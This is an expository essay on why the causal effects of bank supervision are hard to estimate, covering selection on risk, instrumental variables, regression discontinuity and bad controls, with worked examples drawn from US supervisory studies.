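# Identification problems in estimating the causal effects of regulatory oversight

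## What would it mean for oversight to work, and how could anyone measure it?

In regulatory oversight, inspectors, examiners and resident supervisors monitor individual firms on a government's behalf and press them to correct problems. Governments oversee factories, polluters, nuclear plants and banks this way because they believe close monitoring makes firms safer. That belief is hard to test because an inspector's visit may change what happens at a plant, and nobody can observe the same plant in the same year without the visit. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several accounts of cause and effect, and collecting more of the same data does not narrow them down.

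The richest evidence comes from banking, which governments have a particular reason to supervise. One bank's failure can cause others to fail. Depositors whose money the state insures also have little reason to check how the bank uses it, so its owners can take risks that expose other people to losses.

Governments oversee banks through regulation and supervision, which people often confuse. Regulation is the set of rules, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold (capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything). Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, describe supervision as monitoring individual banks, judging how well they manage their risks, and making them fix problems, including those that break no rule. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a problem of this kind that supervisors were responsible for addressing.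 Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, points out that its reported capital was well above the legal minimum because the rules let a bank of its size disregard falling market prices on bonds it had not sold. The bank reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion.

### What bank supervisors do

In the United States, three federal agencies share bank supervision with the states: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks. Their basic tool is the examination, a scheduled inspection that ends in a rating. Examiners read internal reports, question auditors, risk managers and directors, and check transactions against the bank's own policies.

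The rating is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then use their judgment, rather than an average, to give the bank a composite grade on the same scale. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the supervisory agencies reported that across ratings from 2000 to 2025 the management grade appeared to have the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years. This matters for anyone using the ratings as data, because management probably leaves the most room for an examiner's opinion.

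According to Tarullo, a badly rated bank pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers, and a bank without a composite rating of 1 or 2 cannot belong to the same group as an investment bank.

The CAMELS rating scale is about to change. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC, the council through which US agencies agree on examination standards, announced final revisions that keep the basic structure but tie ratings more closely to risks that would materially affect a bank's finances (FFIEC, 2026). Each agency still has to adopt them. OCC examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts the new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). In August the OCC and the FDIC had already directed examiners toward material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and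 FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The published research therefore describes an older style of examination, and a rating of 3 in 2028 may not be comparable to a 3 in 2015.

When examiners find a problem, they usually start by privately issuing a "matter requiring attention" or a "matter requiring immediate attention", which sets out steps the bank must take. If the bank does not comply, the agency can escalate to a public enforcement action, cap the bank's growth or fine it. Agencies can also remove a bank's officials, delay a merger it wants or order it to stop an unsafe practice. The last resort is to close the bank, which was almost the only formal remedy the OCC had in its early decades and was often too drastic to use. Congress added most of the intermediate steps from 1966 onward. The public sees very little of this, because ratings and private demands are confidential.

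Regulators monitor the largest banks through embedded supervision, in which a dedicated team watches one bank continuously, often from inside its offices, rather than visiting periodically. The team talks constantly with the bank's staff about matters that no statute mentions. Its effect is harder to estimate than that of an examination, which has a date, so researchers can compare the bank before and after. Because an embedded team stays for years, the data may not cover any period before it arrived.

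### What counts as working

*Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the Basel Committee of international bank supervisors, defines effective supervision as promoting the safety and soundness of banks by assessing risks promptly, finding material shortcomings and making sure that banks remedy them in time. This definition allows for some bank failures. The review emphasises remedies partly because it is so difficult to trace the effect of a single supervisory measure on the safety of the whole banking system. This emphasis makes effectiveness easier to track, but a supervisor could get every shortcoming fixed and still not know whether the fixes prevented anything.

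There is also no agreed target. Tarullo notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. The target cannot be perfect safety, because a bank with no risk would hold government bonds and make no loans. An environmental agency can measure emissions from a chimney, but nobody can directly observe a bank's probability of failure, so researchers rely on proxies such as the share of loans that go bad.

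### The comparison nobody can observe

Suppose the outcome is that share of bad loans. Write Yᵢ(1) for what it would be at bank *i* under close supervision, and Yᵢ(0) for what it would be at the same bank, over the same period, without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of supervision on bank *i* is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

If 2% of a bank's loans would go bad with supervision and 3% without it, the effect of supervision is minus one percentage point. But the bank either had supervision or did not, so only one of the two rates can be observed, and measuring it more carefully does not reveal the other.

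The obvious remedy is to compare banks that had close supervision (D = 1) with banks that did not (D = 0). Writing E for an average, the gap between the two groups splits into two parts:

E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + { E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] }.

The first term on the right is the quantity to be estimated, the average effect on the banks under close supervision. The expression in braces is the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. It would be zero on average if supervisors assigned examiners by lottery, but they do not.

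Confounding occurs when something affects both how much oversight a firm gets and how the firm fares. In a local recession, for example, loans go bad and examiners visit more often, so visits and bad loans rise together even if neither causes the other. The most troublesome case in this field is selection on risk, in which supervisors give more attention to banks they already think are in trouble.

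Researchers have a few standard ways around confounding, each of which trades the lottery for an assumption.

An instrument is something that changes how much oversight a firm gets and affects the outcome only through that change. At some US banks, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the bank on a schedule fixed by law, so whose turn it is should have nothing to do with the bank's health. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used that rotation to compare the two sets of supervisors. Researchers mostly have to argue that an instrument does not affect the outcome in some other way, because the data cannot fully confirm it.

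Difference-in-differences compares the change in an outcome at affected firms with the change at unaffected firms. When an agency closes a regional office, for example, researchers can test whether bad loans rose more at the banks that office oversaw than at banks whose office stayed open. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the closure.

In matching, a researcher pairs each treated firm with an untreated firm that has similar measured characteristics. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) found that the largest banks within a Federal Reserve district get extra attention because of their rank, and compared them with otherwise similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. Matching accounts only for characteristics the researcher can measure, which usually don't include an examiner's private worry about a bank.

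Even a successful design tends to estimate only a local effect, the effect on firms whose oversight the instrument changed. For example, the rotation between state and federal supervisors covers state-chartered banks, so it yields no direct estimate for national banks, which the OCC always supervises.

### Four effects that share a name

An estimand is the exact effect a study sets out to measure, including which change, which outcome and which firms it concerns. People who argue about whether "supervision works" often have different changes in mind. They may mean more hours of attention, a stricter examiner, more frequent visits, or having a supervisor at all. Studies exist for each, and their results are not interchangeable.

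Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that banks that received more hours of supervisory attention had less risky loans and steadier income, and were no less profitable than similar banks. Stricter supervision seems to cost banks more. According to Repullo's summary in *Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2025), Beyhaghi and colleagues (2024) found that banks with tougher-than-expected ratings took less risk over the following year but also earned less and lent more slowly. Rezende and Wu (2014), cited by Hirtle and Kovner, studied the frequency of examinations using a change in the size threshold that determines how often examiners come. Banks examined more often had lower loan losses and higher profits.

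So the effect on profits is roughly zero, negative or positive, depending on which change in oversight one studies. I see no contradiction in that, because these are different estimands. An examiner with more time may find problems that the bank is glad to know about, while a harsher examiner may find the same problems as a lenient one but penalize the bank more for them.

Having a supervisor at all is the hardest of these changes to study, since almost every bank has one. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) came close by using a sudden reduction in oversight, after which institutions took more risk and failures became more expensive. But most studies compare some supervision with somewhat more. The first ten hours examiners spend in a bank may achieve a great deal even if the hundredth achieves nothing, and a study of extra hours would miss that effect. Conversely, proof that banks behave worse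 with no supervisor would not show that hiring more examiners is worth the money.

Repullo uses a mathematical model to separate the effect of having a supervisor from the effect of the supervisor's strictness. A bank takes insured deposits and chooses how risky an asset to buy. Before the asset pays out, the supervisor receives a noisy signal of the final return and may close the bank, which leaves the owners with nothing. A strict supervisor closes the bank whenever the expected return is less than what the bank owes its depositors. A lenient one closes it only when selling the asset now should bring in more than waiting. Banks take the most risk with no supervisor, less with the lenient one and the least with the strict one.

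Less risk-taking does not necessarily mean that oversight has worked. In Repullo's model, a strict supervisor reduces risk-taking but also closes banks that would have been worth more if they had stayed open, and society is worse off than under a lenient supervisor. Repullo assumes that a bank's failure harms nobody outside it, so the strict supervisor might be better where failures spread.

### Why supervision is hard to separate from regulation

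Supervisors both enforce the rules and go beyond them, so an apparent effect of supervision may be the effect of finally enforcing a capital requirement. The rules also depend on supervisors. Tarullo gives the example of an early international standard that required no capital against credit lines of up to one year. Banks responded by writing many lines that lasted just under a year. They complied fully but carried more risk than the rule's designers had assumed, and it took supervisors with access to the banks to notice. In a case like this, the size of supervision's effect depends on which rules are in force and how banks have adapted to them, so there is no single effect to find.

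Governments tend to change supervision and the rules themselves at the same time. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve was reorganizing supervision into five regions while planning to raise the size thresholds at which tougher standards begin. If banks behave differently in 2028, a simple before-and-after comparison will not show which change was responsible.

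### What the reviews conclude

In the journal version of their review, Hirtle and Kovner (2022) conclude that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but they find less consensus on whether it also reduces credit. Three years later, Badev and colleagues reach much the same view, reporting that on-site inspections lead banks to manage risk more conservatively, for instance by setting aside more money against bad loans. Repullo goes further and calls the evidence on risk-taking "strong".

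The disagreement about credit is partly about which borrowers lose it. Passalacqua and colleagues found that lending fell after surprise inspections at small Italian banks, but that the whole reduction came from loans to troubled firms, and that total lending recovered over the following quarters as banks turned to healthier borrowers. Studies of the eurozone's largest banks, which came under a common supervisor in 2014, found lower risk and, at least at first, less credit. Older American work mostly links stricter examinations to slower loan growth, though estimates of the size range from trivial to substantial.

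The two reviews are less independent than they look, because Badev and colleagues rely heavily on Hirtle and Kovner's reading of the evidence on credit. Badev and colleagues also warn that not all the findings they collect have been scientifically validated. The phrase "more intensive supervision" combines hours, strictness and frequency, which the individual studies suggest have different drawbacks. Still, the reviews agree on the direction of the effects across many countries and methods. How much confidence this agreement deserves depends on whether the studies have dealt with confounding or many of them share the same flaw.

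## Why do the most closely supervised firms look the riskiest?

Selection on risk is the flaw that studies of supervision are most likely to share. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 banks are sound, with a 1% chance of failing this year, and the other 200 are troubled, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that extra scrutiny halves any bank's chance of failing. Supervisors can mostly tell which banks are in trouble, so they give extra scrutiny to 90% of the troubled banks and only 10% of the sound ones.

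| Group | Banks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watched, sound | 80 | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Watched, troubled | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| **All watched** | 260 | 18.4 | 7.1% |
| Not watched, sound | 720 | 7.2 | 1% |
| Not watched, troubled | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| **All not watched** | 740 | 11.2 | 1.5% |

The watched banks fail nearly five times as often as the others, so anyone who saw only the two totals would conclude that scrutiny is bad for banks. In fact it prevented about 18 failures. Without it, 14.15% of the watched banks would have failed, so its true effect on them is −7.08 percentage points. But the watched banks would have done worse than the unwatched ones anyway, by 12.64 points, and this selection term swamps the effect:

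−7.08 + 12.64 = +5.56.

Comparing banks with the same rating can still mislead if the rating misses some troubled banks. Suppose it flags 150 of the 200 troubled banks and none of the sound ones, and that a flag doesn't change a troubled bank's chance of scrutiny. Among the flagged banks, 10% of the watched banks and 20% of the others fail, which correctly shows that scrutiny halves the risk. But the 850 unflagged banks include 50 troubled ones, and supervisors are watching 45 of those. In this group, 3.9% of the watched banks fail, about 3.5 times the 1.1% rate among the others. The rating would have to flag about 195 of the 200 troubled banks for the two rates in this group to be equal, and scrutiny would then appear to have no effect.

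### Where supervisors spend their time

The law requires some of this selection. Rezende and Wu (2014), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, explain that examiners must visit a US bank at least every 12 months. They may wait up to 18 months only if the bank is small, has plenty of capital and good ratings, has not recently changed hands and is not subject to a formal enforcement action.

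Supervisors also use their discretion to spend more time on weak banks. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) used internal Federal Reserve records of the hours staff spent on about 770 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1998 and 2014. Each company has a confidential rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). Companies rated 2 received about 1.6 times as many hours as companies of the same size rated 1, those rated 3 about 3.7 times as many, and those rated 5 about 6.4 times as many.

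Regulators examine banks more often and for longer when the banks are close to failure. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential data on all US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. On average, an examination began 415 days after the previous one, but at banks within a year of failure the gap was 177 days. Examinations at those banks lasted 51 days on average, compared with 31 days at all banks. More than 80% of the banks that failed had faced a public enforcement action by a federal agency, compared with 35% of those that did not.

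Correia and colleagues call this part of their work descriptive, because supervisors' actions and banks' outcomes depend on each other, and they estimate the effect of strictness separately. It is more plausible that supervisors could see the failures coming than that examinations and enforcement actions were leading causes of them. Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within the next three years, while 6% of banks rated 4 and 30% of banks rated 5 did.

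Selection also happens over time. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by roughly half after the 2007–09 financial crisis, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. Someone looking at a chart of examiners and troubled banks over those years could easily conclude that the new examiners contributed to the trouble.

### What supervisors know and researchers do not

Eisenbach and colleagues built a model of how supervisors divide their time, and it shows which way selection pushes the results. In the model each bank has an underlying distress score for the coming year, and it gets into serious trouble if the score rises above zero. Leaving aside the bank's size, the score is

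R − γh + η + ε.

R is the risk that the bank's rating already captures. The next term is the effect of supervision, where h is the logarithm of the hours that supervisors spend on the bank and γ (gamma), which the researcher wants to know, is how much those hours reduce distress. The signal η (eta) is bad news that supervisors have and the researcher lacks, such as a worrying conversation with the bank's treasurer a month after the last rating. The last term, ε (epsilon), is bad luck that neither foresees.

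Supervisors in each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts have a fixed number of hours to share out. They try to minimize the total probability of distress among the banks in their district, giving some banks more weight than others. The best they can do is to add hours at each bank until one more hour there would achieve no more than it would elsewhere. An hour achieves more at a bank close to trouble than at a very safe one, so hours rise with the rated risk R and also with the private signal η. Among banks of the same size and rating, this gives roughly

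h = m + kη + z,

where m is a constant, k is a positive number, and z is everything else that affects hours, such as how busy the examiners are with other banks.

Now suppose a researcher who cannot see η simply regresses distress on hours. In a simplified linear version of the model, where z is unrelated to η and ε, the estimated effect of hours will be

−γ + k·Var(η) / (k²·Var(η) + Var(z)),

where Var stands for variance. The right answer is −γ. The extra term is always positive, so it pushes the estimate toward zero and, if it is large enough, makes supervision look harmful.

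The extra term does not depend on the number of banks, so a bigger sample does not shrink it. It is smaller when z varies a lot, that is, when much of the variation in hours is unrelated to risk. It grows with Var(η), so the more supervisors know beyond what is in the rating, the less effective they appear.

### What instruments change

An instrument isolates the part of h that comes from z. Eisenbach and colleagues used three. The first is the workload at other banks in the same district, since examiners with many large or badly rated banks to cover have less time for each. The second is whether the bank is among the largest in its district. The third is the number of examinations a bank had the year before, which they used for small, healthy banks that need an examination only every other year.

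The table shows their estimates of how doubling a company's hours changes the probability of trouble the following year. Severe stress means the company failed or had a rating of 4 or 5 at some point in the year, and low profit means a return on assets in the bottom tenth of the sample.

| Outcome | Average probability | Effect without instruments | Effect with instruments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
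| Severe stress | 5.3% | 0.0 points | −2.3 points |
| Low profit | 10.3% | 0.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Failure | 0.5% | −0.2 points | −1.2 points |

Supervisory hours seem to have no effect on severe stress when estimated without instruments, but with instruments, doubling the hours removes nearly half of it. The true effect and the selection term in the formula above happened to be about the same size, so they canceled out in the estimate without instruments.

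The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The 2.3-point figure treats a doubling of hours as a one-unit increase in the logarithm of hours, but a doubling is only about 0.69 of a unit, so 1.6 points may be closer. The estimated reduction in failure is larger than the average failure rate, which cannot be literally true because a probability cannot fall below zero. Used one at a time, the instruments give reductions in severe stress of 1.9 points (workload), 5.9 points (district rank) and 3.0 points (examination timing), although the differences between them are within statistical error.

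The obvious weakness of the workload instrument is that a regional recession would create more work at neighboring banks and could also hurt the bank in question, making a lack of supervision look more dangerous than it is. Eisenbach and colleagues mainly address this by controlling for the bank's own rating, which is a little awkward because their model assumes that ratings miss some information. But their results are similar when they allow for lasting differences between districts, and the workload instrument gives the smallest of the three estimates, whereas bias from regional recessions would have made it larger.

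Rezende and Wu found a similar contrast using the size threshold for less frequent examinations as their instrument. In an ordinary regression, an extra 100 days between examinations is associated with a rise of only 0.02 percentage points in the share of bad loans and a fall of 0.07 points in return on equity. With the instrument, the rise is 0.64 points and the fall is 1.68 points.

### Why more controls do not solve the problem

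Researchers without an instrument can control for more variables, but this does not help much if examiners act on recent bad news about a particular bank before it reaches any dataset. When Eisenbach and colleagues found no effect on severe stress, their regression already controlled for size, the year, and the current and previous ratings. The ordinary regressions of Rezende and Wu also removed every permanent difference between banks by comparing each bank with itself at other times. Both approaches could still miss such news. Researchers with access to confidential examination reports could make η smaller, but they could not check how much of it was left.

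Some controls also add new bias. Economists call a variable a bad control if the treatment can change it. Ratings are an example, because a closer examination may uncover problems and lead to a worse rating.

Suppose supervisors use a lottery to pick 1,000 of 2,000 banks for extra scrutiny. Each half contains 800 sound banks and 200 troubled ones, with the same risks of failure as before. This time scrutiny does nothing to prevent failure and only helps examiners spot trouble. They downgrade 180 of the troubled banks under extra scrutiny, but only 100 of those in the other half. In each half 4.8% of the banks fail, so comparing failure rates correctly shows that scrutiny has no effect on failure.

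But a researcher who controls for ratings by comparing only banks that kept good ones will find that 1.5% of the watched banks failed, compared with 3.1% of the others. Scrutiny only moved troubled banks out of the well-rated group, but it appears to have halved the risk of failure. This error makes supervision look more effective than it is, whereas selection on risk makes it look less effective, so a study with both problems could overestimate or underestimate its effect.

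The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general reason why comparing watched and unwatched banks with the same rating can mislead. Each bank has a rating it would get with scrutiny, M(1), and one it would get without, M(0). Among banks with good ratings, the watched ones have a good M(1) and the unwatched ones have a good M(0). These are different kinds of banks unless scrutiny leaves ratings unchanged. Another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), recommends as a general rule not controlling for anything that happens after the treatment, but accepts that some such controls are harmless.

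That rule is hard to follow in studies of supervision. Eisenbach and colleagues use each company's rating at the end of the same year in which they count the hours, so some of the supervision came before the rating and may have changed it. Their instruments do not fix this. If the extra hours uncovered hidden trouble, the heavily supervised companies that kept a good rating would be unusually safe, and the estimated benefit of hours would be too large. If the hours instead led companies to fix their problems and earn a better rating, controlling for the rating would hide part of the benefit. But without that control, regional recessions could bias the estimates from the workload instrument.

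The same dilemma arises in difference-in-differences studies. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether closing a supervisory office led to more bad loans. Fast loan growth may also lead to bad loans, and the closure may itself have affected loan growth. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that both of the usual approaches are hard to justify here. Controlling for loan growth measured after the closure requires assuming that the closure did not affect it. Leaving loan growth out requires assuming that it is irrelevant to how bad loans would have changed without the closure.

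### Banks that choose their supervisor

Supervisors choose which banks to watch closely, but US banks can also choose who supervises them. The OCC supervises banks with a national charter, while a bank with a state charter answers to its state and also to the Federal Reserve if it joins the Federal Reserve System, or to the FDIC if it doesn't. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) counts 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, about a third of them linked to mergers. Over that period, 10.8% of banks switched at least once.

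The choice of charter can matter a great deal to a bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgrade banks about twice as often as state examiners do. The choice also matters to the agencies, some of which depend on fees from banks. Rosen reports that the OCC lost 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

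Because banks can choose their supervisor, differences in failure rates between agencies reflect both the agencies' supervision and the kinds of banks that choose them. Excluding switches that followed mergers, Rosen found that banks about to switch agencies were about as profitable as other banks but somewhat riskier. After the switch, their profits generally held steady or rose, and their risk of failure did not increase. Rosen takes this as evidence against a "race for the bottom", in which agencies compete for banks by supervising them less strictly.

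In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) uses the fees that agencies charge to isolate the effect of switching, and finds that banks get better ratings after they switch. Banks that switch also fail more often than other banks with the same rating. Rezende interprets these results to mean that agencies attract banks by rating newcomers more leniently than similar banks they already supervise.

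Both studies could be right. If a new supervisor rates generously, some banks that have just switched and are rated 2 may deserve a 3. Those banks will then fail more often than other banks rated 2, even if switching did not change their risk. The same grade can mean different things at different agencies, which is another reason not to rely on ratings as a control.

The mix of banks that switch has probably changed since Rosen's data ended. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, restricts switching by troubled banks (Federal Reserve, *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks*, 2012), so recent switchers may be healthier than earlier ones. The Richmond Fed reported in 2019 that most switches since the financial crisis had been by small banks moving to state charters because state supervisors were closer and offered more tailored treatment. Fifth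 Third, one of the largest US banks, had switched to a national charter because it wanted to deal with the OCC instead of many states.

Alix (2026), in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy*, cites a lawyer who says that more banks are considering a change of charter as part of their plans to grow under lighter regulation. Anyone comparing national and state banks over the next few years will have to separate the effect of their supervisors from differences in size and ambition.

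### What simple comparisons between countries found

Some of the best-known evidence against supervision comes from comparing countries. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, surveyed regulators in 107 countries and scored how much power each country gave its bank supervisors. After allowing for other features of regulation, they found no relationship between supervisory power and either the share of bad loans or the chance of a banking crisis.

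Levine (2005), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, summarized a series of such studies. The studies covered supervisory powers such as suspending a bank's dividends, replacing its managers and making it set aside money against losses. None found that stronger powers made banks less fragile. Levine concluded that for most countries strengthening these powers "will make things worse, not better".

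Selection on risk could produce this result even if supervision worked. Countries with fragile banks have more reason to give their supervisors strong powers, and governments often add powers after a crisis. Barth and colleagues warn about this problem. Their data on supervision come from a single date, mostly 1999, so they could not see whether crises or strong powers came first. They tried instrumental variables, and they found very little change in the few policies whose history they could trace. That counts somewhat against crises having led to the policies, but countries with fragile banks might have had strong supervisors all along.

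Rezende and Wu quote Levine's conclusion and offer selection as one explanation for it. Their American results do not prove that selection had the same effect in the international data, but they show that a weak relationship is poor evidence of a weak effect.

Levine prefers a political explanation, in which politicians and supervisors use their power over banks to steer credit to their friends. Some evidence supports this. Bank lending is more corrupt in countries with stronger supervisory powers, and the harmful effects of those powers disappear where political and legal institutions work well. Selection on risk does not obviously predict that pattern, so Levine may well be right about badly governed countries. But Levine also found no benefit from stronger powers in well-governed countries, and selection on risk could have obscured one.

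These studies also measure a different treatment from the American ones. A country can give its supervisors every power on Levine's list but employ too few examiners to use them, so a finding about legal powers is weak evidence about the value of an extra hour of examination.

Lee and Lu (2015), in *Do bank regulation and supervision matter*, returned to the question with evidence from the 2007–09 crisis. Their results support capital requirements and monitoring by private investors, two of the three parts of Basel II, the international banking standard of the time. They do not list the third part, official supervision, as supported. This is little further evidence against supervision, because if selection hides the benefits of supervision in one comparison between countries, it will probably hide them in another.

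## Can the rules that assign examiners replace random assignment?

Some of the rules that agencies use to assign examiners seem to have little to do with a bank's risk, although the assignment is not random. State and federal agencies take turns examining the same bank. Examiners come more often once a bank's assets pass a set amount. A medium-sized bank gets extra attention if it is among the largest in its region. A bank may also get a strict lead examiner because a more lenient one was busy.

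For a rule like this to replace a lottery, the banks on either side of it must have had similar prospects beforehand, and the rule must affect them only through the oversight under study. A lottery guarantees the first condition but not the second. If an agency randomly chose which banks got federal examiners, those banks would get people with different training, habits and bosses all at once, and researchers could not tell from the lottery alone which of these differences mattered.

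### Taking turns

Many state-chartered banks once faced a state and a federal examination in the same year. To reduce the duplication, Congress passed the Riegle Act of 1994, which led federal agencies to accept state examinations in place of their own. State and federal examiners now alternate cycles at most of these banks. A cycle lasts 12 months, or 18 months for smaller banks.

Agarwal and colleagues used confidential ratings from 1996 to 2010 to compare each bank with itself under the two kinds of examiner. In simplified form, they estimated

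rating = a + q + θF + error,

where a is the bank's own usual rating and q is whatever affects all banks in that quarter. F is 1 if federal examiners led the latest examination and 0 if state examiners did, so θ (theta) is the difference in strictness between them. Each bank appears under both, so its choice of charter cannot distort θ.

This assumes that banks are not systematically in worse shape when it is the federal examiner's turn. Agarwal and colleagues found that most turns lasted about as long as the rule requires, and that banks starting with a federal examiner in 1996 resembled those starting with a state examiner on most measures. Controlling for a bank's size, profits and capital barely changed θ.

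A switch to federal examiners worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's rating over time. Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse, while state examiners issued 55% of the upgrades. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more capital, lower profits and more bad loans, but their lending did not grow more slowly. The extra bad loans were probably existing losses that federal examiners made the banks admit.

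The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) objected to an early version of the study by Agarwal and colleagues. It argued that nobody can attribute a rating to one agency, because state and federal examiners share their findings and discuss ratings whichever agency leads the examination. But cooperation should make state and federal ratings more alike, so it cannot easily explain why they differ. Agarwal and colleagues also got the same results after leaving out the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly.

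CSBS has a stronger case when it rejects the idea that the harsher rating must be correct. θ measures the disagreement between state and federal examiners, and the rotation does not show which side is right. Agarwal and colleagues looked at later outcomes and found more bank failures in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. But they also found that a one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widens the gap between state and federal examiners by about half, and a weak economy can cause a bank to fail whoever examines it. They accept that interpreting these patterns causally would require further assumptions.

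Alternation also probably makes the measured difference between examiners too small, for two reasons. If a federal examiner makes a bank raise capital this year, the state examiner will find a stronger bank next year. Banks also prepare for federal visits, and their expenses, profits and bad loans start to shift in the two quarters before the federal team arrives. A lottery that permanently assigned each bank to one agency would avoid both problems.

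A more serious limitation is that banks leave the rotation when they get into trouble. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part, so a downgrade to 3 ends the fixed schedule at the point where supervision may matter most. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Amit Seru, one of the economists behind the study, says the results hold when banks rated 4 and 5 are included. That is somewhat reassuring, but without a fixed schedule, a bank's risk can again influence which agency examines it. Correia and colleagues later used the rotation to study strictness at troubled banks during the 2007–09 crisis.

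Tomy (2026), who discussed that later study at a conference, points out that such results show that stricter supervision is effective, not that having supervision at all is effective. The same limit applies to Agarwal and colleagues' results, because every bank in their sample was supervised throughout.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring the amount of supervision. When rotation began, state-chartered banks went from being examined by both agencies every cycle to being examined by one. Agarwal and colleagues matched them with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose oversight had not changed, and compared the two groups over the eight quarters before and after. The state-chartered banks' ratings improved relative to the other group's. They also held slightly less equity, had lower expenses and earned slightly more. But rotation reduced both how often the stricter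 examiner visited and the total amount of examination, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of strictness and frequency.

### Crossing a size threshold

The rule that lets small, healthy banks wait 18 months between examinations instead of 12 makes it easier to isolate the effect of examination frequency. The size limit was $250 million in assets from 1997 to 2006, then $500 million through 2012, the end of the period Rezende and Wu studied. In 2004, a healthy bank with $245 million could go six months longer between examinations than one with $255 million, which needed an examination every year.

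Comparing firms just above and just below a cutoff like this is called regression discontinuity. The method assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes gradually with size, so any sudden jump at the cutoff comes from the rule. Examiners may visit a small bank more often than the law requires, so crossing the cutoff changes the average wait by less than six months. Researchers allow for this by dividing one jump by another:

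effect of one extra day = jump in bad loans ÷ jump in days between examinations.

Suppose banks just below the cutoff waited 50 days longer for an examination on average, and their share of bad loans was 0.32 percentage points higher. The effect would be 0.64 percentage points per 100 extra days, which is what Rezende and Wu estimated from about 7,500 banks.

Their main regression uses banks of every size and fits flexible curves to the relationship between size and performance. A badly fitted curve could show a jump that isn't there, so they repeated the analysis with only the 1,348 banks within $50 million of a cutoff. The effect on bad loans rose slightly, to 0.73 points per 100 days, and the fall in return on equity grew from 1.68 to 2.52 points. More flexible curves made almost no difference.

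The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Over three years, a bank examined every 18 months has two examinations, while a bank examined every 12 months has three. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that one fewer examination would add about 1.2 percentage points to a bank's share of bad loans, which is a lot for a bank that examiners already considered healthy.

The usual worry about a size cutoff is that firms can manage their size. A bank with $260 million in assets might sell some loans to get under the cutoff. If the managers who most want to avoid examiners also take the most risk, banks just below the cutoff will have more bad loans even if examinations do nothing. An unusual cluster of banks just below the cutoff would suggest that banks are managing their size.

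Two features of the study reduce this risk. Rezende and Wu measure a bank's size the year before they measure the gap between its examinations, so a bank that shrank at the last minute would not cross the cutoff in their data. They also compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of owners who are always reckless. But neither feature would rule out bias from a bank that held down its size for several years because it was starting to take more risk.

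Other rules may change at the same cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the FDIC stopped alternating exams with the states at $250 million and began examining banks jointly with them. A state-chartered bank that grew past that size would therefore be examined more often, and the stricter FDIC examiners would be there every time. To address this, Rezende and Wu repeated their analysis on national banks, which the OCC always examines. The effect on bad loans fell from 0.64 to 0.42 points per 100 days but remained statistically significant. The effect on return on equity was almost the same size as before, but with fewer banks it was no longer significant.

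The national banks do not remove every overlap. In 2014, holding companies with more than $500 million in assets had to file detailed financial reports with the Federal Reserve, regardless of their banks' charters. If that requirement already applied during the study period, it could have improved banks' management or drawn attention to their problems. Because the examination cutoff moved in 2006, researchers could check whether the jump in bad loans moved with it. If it did, a rule with a fixed size cutoff could not explain the whole pattern, although a rule that changed at the same time still could.

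### Being among the biggest in the district

Twelve regional Reserve Banks supervise holding companies, each in its own district. The district borders have been the same since 1913, but the geography of banking has changed a good deal. In 2014 the fifth-largest holding company in the New York district had $516 billion in assets. The fifth-largest in the St. Louis district had $12 billion, and would have ranked far lower in New York.

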